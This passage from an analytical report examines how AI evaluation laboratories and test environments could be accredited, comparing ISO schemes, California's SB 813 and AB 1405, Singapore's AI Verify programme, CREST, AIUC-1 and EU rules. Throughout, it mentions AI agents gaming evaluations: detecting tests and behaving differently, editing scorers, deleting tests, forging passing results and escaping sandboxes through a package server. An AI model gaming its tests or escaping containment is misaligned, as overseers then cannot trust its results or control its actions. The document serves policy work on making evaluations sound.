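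The government institutes have not filled the gap. Their international network postponed tests of agents, and UK AISI's account of the network's discussions left open how evaluators should test whole AI systems, as opposed to models. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory write and validate its own method, so two laboratories could hold the same accreditation even if one searches a sandbox for holes for an hour and the other for a month. Both would also have trouble proving that their search was good enough. A thermometer laboratory can check its instruments against the freezing point of water. An AI laboratory can test its search on a sandbox built with a known hole, but it can't test it on a sandbox known to have no holes, because nobody can supply one.

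Calibration also assumes that equipment behaves the same during a check as afterwards. A model that can detect the check may behave differently, and repeating the check would not help if the model detected it every time.

Accreditation can still work when the subject wants to defeat the test. A2LA has a programme for anti-doping laboratories, whose subjects sometimes try hard to hide what they have taken. Officials seal the athlete's sample, and the laboratory analyses it elsewhere. SplitBench relies on a similar separation when it moves the agent's files to a fresh machine. Organisers also send anti-doping laboratories disguised samples to check whether the laboratories catch them.

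These safeguards depend on the laboratory being honest. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, staff of the accredited Russian laboratory helped swap incriminating urine samples for clean ones. Accreditation had shown that they could do the analysis, but not that they would resist pressure from their own government. An AI evaluation laboratory inside a developer, or inside a ministry that wanted a particular model to succeed, might face similar pressure.

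### Five-year cycles and seven-week leads

ISO/IEC 17011 allows an accreditation cycle of up to five years and requires an assessment at least every two years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the median time between changes of the leading model was about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about 15 times between assessments two years apart and about 37 times in a five-year cycle.

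This comparison exaggerates the problem a little. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the previous one, and being more capable overall doesn't necessarily make it better at cheating. But one large improvement could be enough for a model to defeat a sandbox, and that improvement might come shortly after an assessment.

A body could accredit the laboratory's process for retesting instead of a fixed environment. The laboratory might promise to rerun all known attacks within two days of getting a new model, spend a set budget searching for new attacks, and suspend any environment that failed. Accreditation bodies already grant some laboratories a flexible scope, which lets them change methods within agreed limits without seeking approval for each change. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly calls for continuous verification that updates as systems change.

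This is a good answer to the timing problem, because the assessor would only have to establish that the laboratory had kept up with every model. Each retest would still take the laboratory some time. If a retest took two weeks and a model led for seven weeks, the environment's certificate would have to exclude the strongest model for more than a quarter of its time in the lead.

Assessors would also have to examine enough of the retests. Suppose a laboratory had carried out 15 since the last visit and skimped on three. An assessor who read three records at random would have a 48% chance of missing all the bad ones. Reading six would reduce that to about 18%. It would be better to require the laboratory to submit each result as it came in, so that the assessor could see which model's retest had taken suspiciously little time.

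Even a perfect record would show only that the laboratory had followed its procedure. If the procedure relied on public models while developers tested stronger ones in-house, the laboratory could complete every retest on schedule and still miss the attacks that matter most. An accreditation body can refuse to accredit a laboratory that lacks access to the right model, but it cannot make the developer grant that access.

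### Who writes the criteria

A standard for AI evaluation would have to specify how long a search should last and which attacks it should include. At ISO, national standards bodies send experts to committees that work by consensus, which means resolving sustained objections from any important interest group. Many of the experts work for companies, including AI developers, which can pay for their time. Developers' staff know how the systems work, and a standard written without them could be impractical, but they also have an interest in cheap tests and limited access for outsiders.

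Jerry McNerney, the California senator behind a new law on verification organisations, called on countries and companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. He wants the committees to help evaluators do their work properly, but a committee created by a developer could instead decide how thoroughly evaluators may examine that developer.

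NIST has tried to involve more people in writing standards through what it calls "zero drafts". It collects comments from anyone interested, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. In 2025, it published an outline for such a draft on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A public draft gives people who can't attend two years of committee meetings a chance to influence the text early. But the committee can still rewrite it, and NIST's outline offered a general framework for planning and reporting tests, which is much less specific than a procedure for attacking a scorer.

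The Frontier Model Forum's report shows what developers might bring to a committee. It describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's own tests, testing its claims by different methods, and supplying expertise it lacks. The report also describes the limits of each. For example, it says that reviewing a test's methodology cannot catch errors in implementation or problems that appear only when the test runs. A reviewer who read ExploitGym's design would have correctly learned that the agents had no direct internet access, but would not have seen any problems that appeared only during the run.

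As a basis for accreditation, the report gives developers too much discretion. They decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and assessors receive only the minimum information necessary. The report also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the tests meant to provide an outside perspective, although ISO would classify those employees as a first party. The Forum presents the report as a description of current practice, not as a standard.

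In its 2025 roadmap on third-party AI assurance, the British government considered certifying professionals, certifying their processes and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with professionals, and planned a consortium to work on a code of ethics, a skills framework and the information that assessors need. Starting there makes sense while technical standards are immature. But Irregular's engineers already knew to check that a fictional company's name was not in use, and still missed one that was. The machines were also connected to the internet, which a professional qualification would not have changed.

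The EU is asking similar questions about the people and firms that evaluate AI models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

A separate effort has used a Delphi study to try to find out what evaluators can agree on. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually anonymously so that senior people have less influence over the rest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review of evaluation practices whose findings went into a Delphi study on consensus standards. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that a group called Evals-Consensus had issued its first guidance after a public consultation and a Delphi study. The guidance asks evaluators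 to adopt shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining and reporting tests.

According to a secondary account of a 2026 Delphi study with 121 participants, probably the same one, AI laboratories, auditors and regulators split over readiness checks that outsiders could verify. Without the study's own figures, we can't tell how deep the disagreement was or who took which side. If the account is right, the experts disagreed about checks that an accreditor would need. A committee working by consensus could then agree on good documentation fairly quickly and leave outside verification optional.

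### The six questions, put to the accreditation system

| Question | An accreditation body checks an AI laboratory | A Common Criteria-style scheme checks an environment |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The laboratory applies. Britain offers one body, while the United States offers several | The environment's owner chooses a licensed laboratory, but the certifier is a national body |
| Who pays it? | The laboratory, through fees | The owner pays the laboratory. The government or the owner funds the certifier |
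| Who can cut off its access? | The laboratory, at the cost of its accreditation. Developers still control access to their models | The owner, who then gets no certificate, and any developer whose model the laboratory needs for its attacks |
| Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? | No. ISO/IEC 17011 forbids it to offer testing or advice | It should not have, though a laboratory's parent company may sell advice |
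| Who controls publication? | The body publishes the laboratory's status and scope, but usually not its full findings | The certifier publishes the certificate and a summary. The detailed test report stays private |
| Who checks the checker? | Peer accreditation bodies, under Global ACI | An accreditation body and the certifier check the laboratory, and other countries' certifiers check the certifier |

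Fees threaten the independence of an accreditation body less than that of a specialist evaluator, because an accreditation body may have thousands of clients. Its weak point is expertise. It would have to hire assessors who understand sandboxes and scorers, and most people with that knowledge work for developers, evaluators or government institutes.

An accreditation body could start before a complete standard exists. Its first scope could cover only checks with a clear right answer, such as whether a sandbox can reach a forbidden address, whether the files match their fingerprints, and whether the scorer rejects an unrepaired program. The body would have to state prominently in the scope that the search for new attacks is not covered.

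## Existing schemes for AI testers and what they leave out

Several organisations, including a Singaporean foundation, a cybersecurity body and a company that also offers insurance for AI agents, began to accredit AI testers in 2026, before a complete standard existed. California passed two laws on AI auditors that year. These schemes mainly assess the organisations that do the testing. None certifies that an evaluation environment resists tampering by the system under test.

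| Scheme | Who applies | Who decides | What a successful applicant gets | How it can lose this | Is the environment examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | AI auditors, including companies, non-profits and universities | The state's Government Operations Agency | Designation as an independent verification organisation | Suspension or termination, under procedures due by 2028 | The law doesn't mention it, but the agency could ask |
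| AB 1405 (California) | Anyone who wants to sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 2029 | The same agency | A place on a public register | Removal for breaking the law's rules | No |
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme (Singapore) | Firms that test generative AI applications | AI Verify Foundation | Accreditation for specific kinds of testing | It lapses after 12 months unless renewed | Not among the published criteria |
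| Security Testing of AI (CREST) | Cybersecurity firms that hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or are applying for it | CREST | Accreditation | No public procedure found in coverage of the launch | Tooling, but apparently not resistance to tampering |
| AIUC-1 | Companies with AI agents, and firms that want to audit them | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | A certificate for the agent, or accreditation for the auditor | The agent faces new tests every quarter | The agent's code and logs, not the test's |

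### Testing business applications

The last three schemes in the table mainly serve companies that buy or deploy AI products. The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes how testers try to make such a product reveal confidential information or give dangerous advice, for example by hiding a malicious prompt in an uploaded file. A firm could be very good at these attacks and never have checked whether an agent can tamper with the test it is taking, for example by editing the scorer.

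Singapore's programme for accrediting AI testers opened on 14 October 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, which runs it, is a subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors compare a firm's testing services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on large language models. They also consider the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore.

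The first five accredited firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said that accreditation recognises specific competencies and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

The foundation also acknowledges that an accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed scope at one point in time, and excludes emergent risks and the risks of connecting to third-party systems. In the billing test, the approved package server might count as a third-party system, so an assessment could leave out the route that OpenAI's agents used to escape.

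IMDA also released a starter kit for testing AI agents on the day the programme opened. Testers using it examine what an agent does throughout a task, not just its final output. This includes the tools the agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). A tester who followed the kit would probably notice an agent deleting the leap-day test, because the command would be in the log. If the foundation began to assess firms against this kit, it would check whether they can spot tampering, but still not whether their environments prevent it.

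CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity firms. Its AI testing scheme comes closest to assessing the skills that an environment accreditor needs. Applicants must have, or be seeking, CREST's accreditation for penetration testing, in which a client pays a firm to try to break into the client's systems. Their staff should therefore know how to attack a sandbox. CREST also assesses a firm's methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions, according to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026).

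The CREST standard covers the model, the agent's tools, the software that coordinates them, and any downstream systems that the AI's outputs affect. A scorer counts as a downstream system because it receives the agent's work directly. The owner of the billing test could therefore hire a CREST-accredited firm to attack the test's scorer. But Tarre doesn't mention any requirement for firms to attack their own test environments before CREST accredits them.

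Buyers also have to check which CREST accreditation a firm holds. The ten firms named in Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026) earned a separate accreditation, introduced in July, that covers using AI responsibly in penetration tests but doesn't show that a firm can test an AI system.

### A certificate for agents

Unlike the other four schemes, AIUC-1 certifies a product as well as recognising the firms that check it. The standard covers the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) issues the certificates. Sensiba, an assurance firm with provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent must then be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can receive a certificate.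 Sensiba will receive full accreditation once it completes a "witness audit", a trial audit used to assess its work.

A scheme for accrediting environments could copy much of this. Reviewing the code and logs, attacking the result and repeating the attacks every quarter would all suit the billing test. At present, though, these checks apply to the agent that customers will use. A certified billing agent would have evidence about its safeguards in production, but not about the sandbox used to measure how well it repairs programs.

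AIUC's adversarial tests must also run in some environment, and neither Sensiba nor Schellman (2026), the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, mentions anyone inspecting it. An agent that could recognise that environment and behave better there might earn a certificate it didn't deserve.

AIUC also has several roles that other industries keep separate. It runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance for AI agents, and auditors need its accreditation. The international standard for accreditation bodies would not allow one organisation to both accredit auditors and sell tests. The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because an insurer that certifies a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage. But AIUC also needs customers, and a lost sale reduces its income immediately, while a claim may arrive years later.

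### Why frontier tests need more

Testing a frontier model (one of the most capable available) requires different precautions from testing a business application. To check whether a hospital's chatbot reveals patients' records, a tester can usually use the finished product with its normal safeguards and fake records. A tester of a frontier model may receive an unreleased version with its filters off and ask it to break into simulated companies. A mistake in the network settings can then harm real companies, as it did in the tests that Irregular built.

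An accreditation earned by testing chatbots is therefore weak evidence that a firm can contain a frontier model. But the two kinds of test overlap when the product is an agent. Ng gave the example of an agent that exploited a weakness in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. An agent that would do that might also exploit a weakness in a scorer.

Vulcan's co-founder, Alex Leung, told The Straits Times that many testers only run public datasets or generic prompts against a client's system. He thinks proper testing has to take account of the system's tools, its data flows and the threats it faces. His firm sells that kind of testing, but his point also applies to evaluation environments, since no list of known flaws included the one in OpenAI's package server.

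### What California's two laws require

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, cover AI models as well as business applications. SB 813 creates a new kind of auditor, the independent verification organisation, and gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit. It does require the agency to state publicly that the rules are not an endorsement of any AI system.

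A designated organisation may accept fees at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Evidence from Gujarat's factories suggests that this can matter a great deal. The auditor must also be free of the company's control and must not depend on it for its operations or management.

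AB 1405 gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public register of auditors. From that date, unregistered auditors may not sell or conduct a covered AI audit. Under SB 813, a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, it probably would not cover a test that a developer commissions out of curiosity.

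Registered auditors must put their registration number on advertisements and pay an annual fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must not punish employees who blow the whistle. These powers are useful, but the legislature's summary of the law doesn't mention any test of an auditor's technical skill, so registration will show that an auditor has accepted certain rules but not that it can secure a sandbox.

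The independence rules also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final version, auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. They must also turn down work if a financial, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. This last rule covers more kinds of relationship than the fixed 12-month periods did, but it is easier to dispute. Licensed accountants can be exempt from these rules because their own board already regulates them.

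### How environment checks could enter SB 813

SB 813 doesn't mention sandboxes, scorers or tampering. Several of its clauses are nonetheless broad enough for the agency to ask about them.

- Applicants must list the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. The agency could require them to describe each environment too, including its network rules, its software versions and the attacks they have tried on it.
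- Applicants must supply any documents the agency needs to verify the application. For the billing test, these could include complete logs and a working copy of the environment that the agency's own specialist could attack.
- The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and has staff with enough technical expertise. It could test this by giving applicants an environment with a planted fault.
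- The agency's suspension procedures must consider six grounds, including lapses in cybersecurity and inadequate documentation. An evaluator whose agents had reached the open internet unnoticed for months could have to answer for both.
- The agency must regularly revise its requirements to reflect new technology and emerging good practice. It could use this to demand new attacks when a more capable model appears.

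The law only requires the agency to have procedures for considering whether to suspend an evaluator after a cybersecurity lapse, so suspension would not be automatic. That seems reasonable, because an evaluator that suffered a minor breach, reported it within an hour and fixed the cause may be safer than one that never looked for breaches.

The wording could also limit environment checks. The designation criteria concern an auditor's work on an AI system or model "in operation". A developer might argue that this excludes tests of unreleased models, even though several of the worst failures of 2026 happened in such tests. The agency could clarify this in its criteria, but a company might then challenge its interpretation.

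Designation would still apply to the organisation, not to each environment. Suppose a designated auditor runs 20 environments, and an agent can tamper with one of them. If the agency examined three at random, it would have an 85% chance of missing the faulty one. The developer whose model ran in that environment could truthfully say that a state-designated auditor had tested the model.

The agency could also learn of changes late. Each designated organisation must report annually on its methods, funding and any changes to its application, and the first report may come no sooner than 12 months after designation. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading model would change about seven times in that year. The agency would need to ask for quicker notice of anything that affects an environment's security.

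Much therefore depends on the people who advise the agency. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may point out tests that make a rival look better than it is, but they all have an interest in keeping the requirements cheap to meet. Someone who has built or broken evaluation environments would have to bring them up before the agency settles on an application form that omits them.

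### Duties and promises for frontier developers

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo audits, whereas California's scheme is voluntary. Developers in Illinois therefore cannot avoid awkward questions by declining an audit. The requirement helps with evaluation environments only if auditors must examine how a developer obtained its test results. Otherwise, an auditor could confirm that a company had carried out every test it promised without checking whether the model could have altered the scores.

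The European Union has stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a company that refuses.

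Article 92 would solve the access problem that limits UK AISI and METR, at least for evaluations the Commission orders. But it gives access to the model and doesn't explicitly cover the developer's test environments. The Commission might be able to obtain an environment's network rules and logs through its separate power to request information. Neither power includes a procedure for certifying an environment.

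The EU's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with exceptions, including when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. Under the Code, evaluators should have relevant expertise and suitable information security. The security requirement could cover a sandbox that leaks, but a company could instead read it as a requirement to protect the model's secrets. It would probably not cover a scorer that accepts forged reports, because such a scorer leaks nothing.

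In the United States, several of the largest AI companies joined a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. It calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a serious gap, because it doesn't specify who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both follow the accord with assessments of very different quality.

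Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may assess AI companies would probably bring it business. Her article also praises a new service that combines an established security audit with AIUC-1 certification, and Schellman is an AIUC-1 auditor. Her criticism still deserves a reply because it concerns what the accord leaves undefined, which anyone can check. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. These remedies are weaker as protection for environments, because an assessor could satisfy all four without ever trying to break a sandbox.

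### The missing certificate

None of the five schemes for testers offers a certificate like the one described earlier for the billing test. AIUC-1 has the right form but certifies agents rather than tests. CREST recognises the right skills but doesn't appear to require firms to use them on their own environments. SB 813 could eventually lead to the right questions, but the agency doesn't have to finish its criteria until 2028.

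This finding covers only published schemes, so someone could still offer such a certificate. A security firm could be certifying environments under private contracts, or CREST's or AIUC's detailed requirements could include an environment check that public accounts omit. But a certificate that customers have never heard of would do little to help them compare test results.

The owner of the billing test could assemble a partial substitute today by hiring a penetration testing firm to attack the sandbox and asking an accredited laboratory to review how the owner validates its methods. Each would give the owner a report limited to its own subject. Nobody would have vouched that a pass on the test is genuine, so there would be no assurance to withdraw when a stronger model arrived.

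### Acting now or waiting

The case for acting now is partly that regulation takes time to set up. California's agency will need more than a year to write its criteria, and the register of auditors comes a year later. If legislators had waited for a settled method of testing sandboxes, auditors might still have been unregulated in the 2030s. Senator Jerry McNerney's office adds in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the state had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI said in a blog post that it would prefer federal requirements but that California's laws were a step in the right direction.

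Opponents said legislators were creating a register before anyone knew what a good audit looks like. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and warned that it would encourage audits of questionable quality, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for the audits. But ICAEW, a British accountancy body, describes a similar worry about certifying AI assurance in the UK, that standards set now may be too static for such a fast-changing field.

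The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

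One clause of SB 813 shows how the protection could work. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an auditor's compliance with a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Even if the audit relied on a test in which the agent had faked its passing results, the developer could still show the court that a designated organisation had followed the standard. The injured person would have to discover the forgery, probably without access to the logs.

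The clause does not grant immunity, and a court could reasonably want to know that a company had sought an outside check. But an audit benefits the developer even if the test behind it was unsound, in which case the public gains nothing. The agency could make this less likely by identifying only standards that require auditors to secure their environments and keep the logs.

Although CDT gave this warning, its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, told CIO Dive that California's laws were the first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. Neither she nor the Chamber gave a reason to delay simple checks, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet. Their doubts apply most strongly to broad claims that a model is safe, because those claims depend on many tests that nobody has validated.

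The New York example suggests that if an early scheme checks only staff qualifications and conflicts of interest, companies may invest in meeting those requirements and then resist anything more demanding. It would be safer to include at least one technical check of the environment from the start, even an easy one, so that applicants expect inspectors to look at their machines.

### The six questions, put to the scheme owners

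| Question | California's agency | AI Verify Foundation | CREST | AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The legislature gave it the job | Testing firms choose to apply | Testing firms choose to apply | Companies choose to have their agents certified |
| Who pays it? | The state, with annual fees from registered auditors | Not the applicants, who pay no fee | A membership body whose members include firms it accredits | It sells certification and insurance |
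| Who can cut off its access? | An applicant can withhold documents, at the risk of refusal | The same | The same | The company whose agent it tests, which would then get no certificate |
| Did it build, or does it run, what it checks? | No | It publishes testing tools that applicants may use | Its members helped to develop the standard | Yes. It runs the technical tests behind its own certificates |
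| Who controls publication? | The agency publishes its criteria. Auditors can redact their annual reports but must give reasons | The foundation names the firms it accredits | CREST names the firms it accredits | AIUC issues the certificate |
| Who checks the checker? | The legislature and the courts | IMDA, its parent | No outside body that Tarre mentions | No outside body that Schellman or Sensiba mentions |

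California's agency is the most independent of the four, but it has the least experience testing AI. It could hire specialists or borrow them from a university, as long as they don't also work for an applicant.

The Singaporean foundation charges no fees, so it loses no income by rejecting a firm. But it has a stake in the programme's growth, because one of its aims is to build up a supply of testing firms and introduce them to customers. It also created Project Moonshot, a toolkit for evaluating language models (AI Verify Foundation). If a firm used that toolkit, the foundation would be judging work that relied on its own software, as UK AISI would if it accredited users of Inspect.

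CREST and AIUC both depend on the industry to survive, CREST on its members and AIUC on its customers, so both have reasons to want most applicants to pass. Either could add an environment check faster than a state agency could, and AIUC already updates its standard every quarter. But an outside body would have to confirm that the check was hard enough that applicants could fail it.
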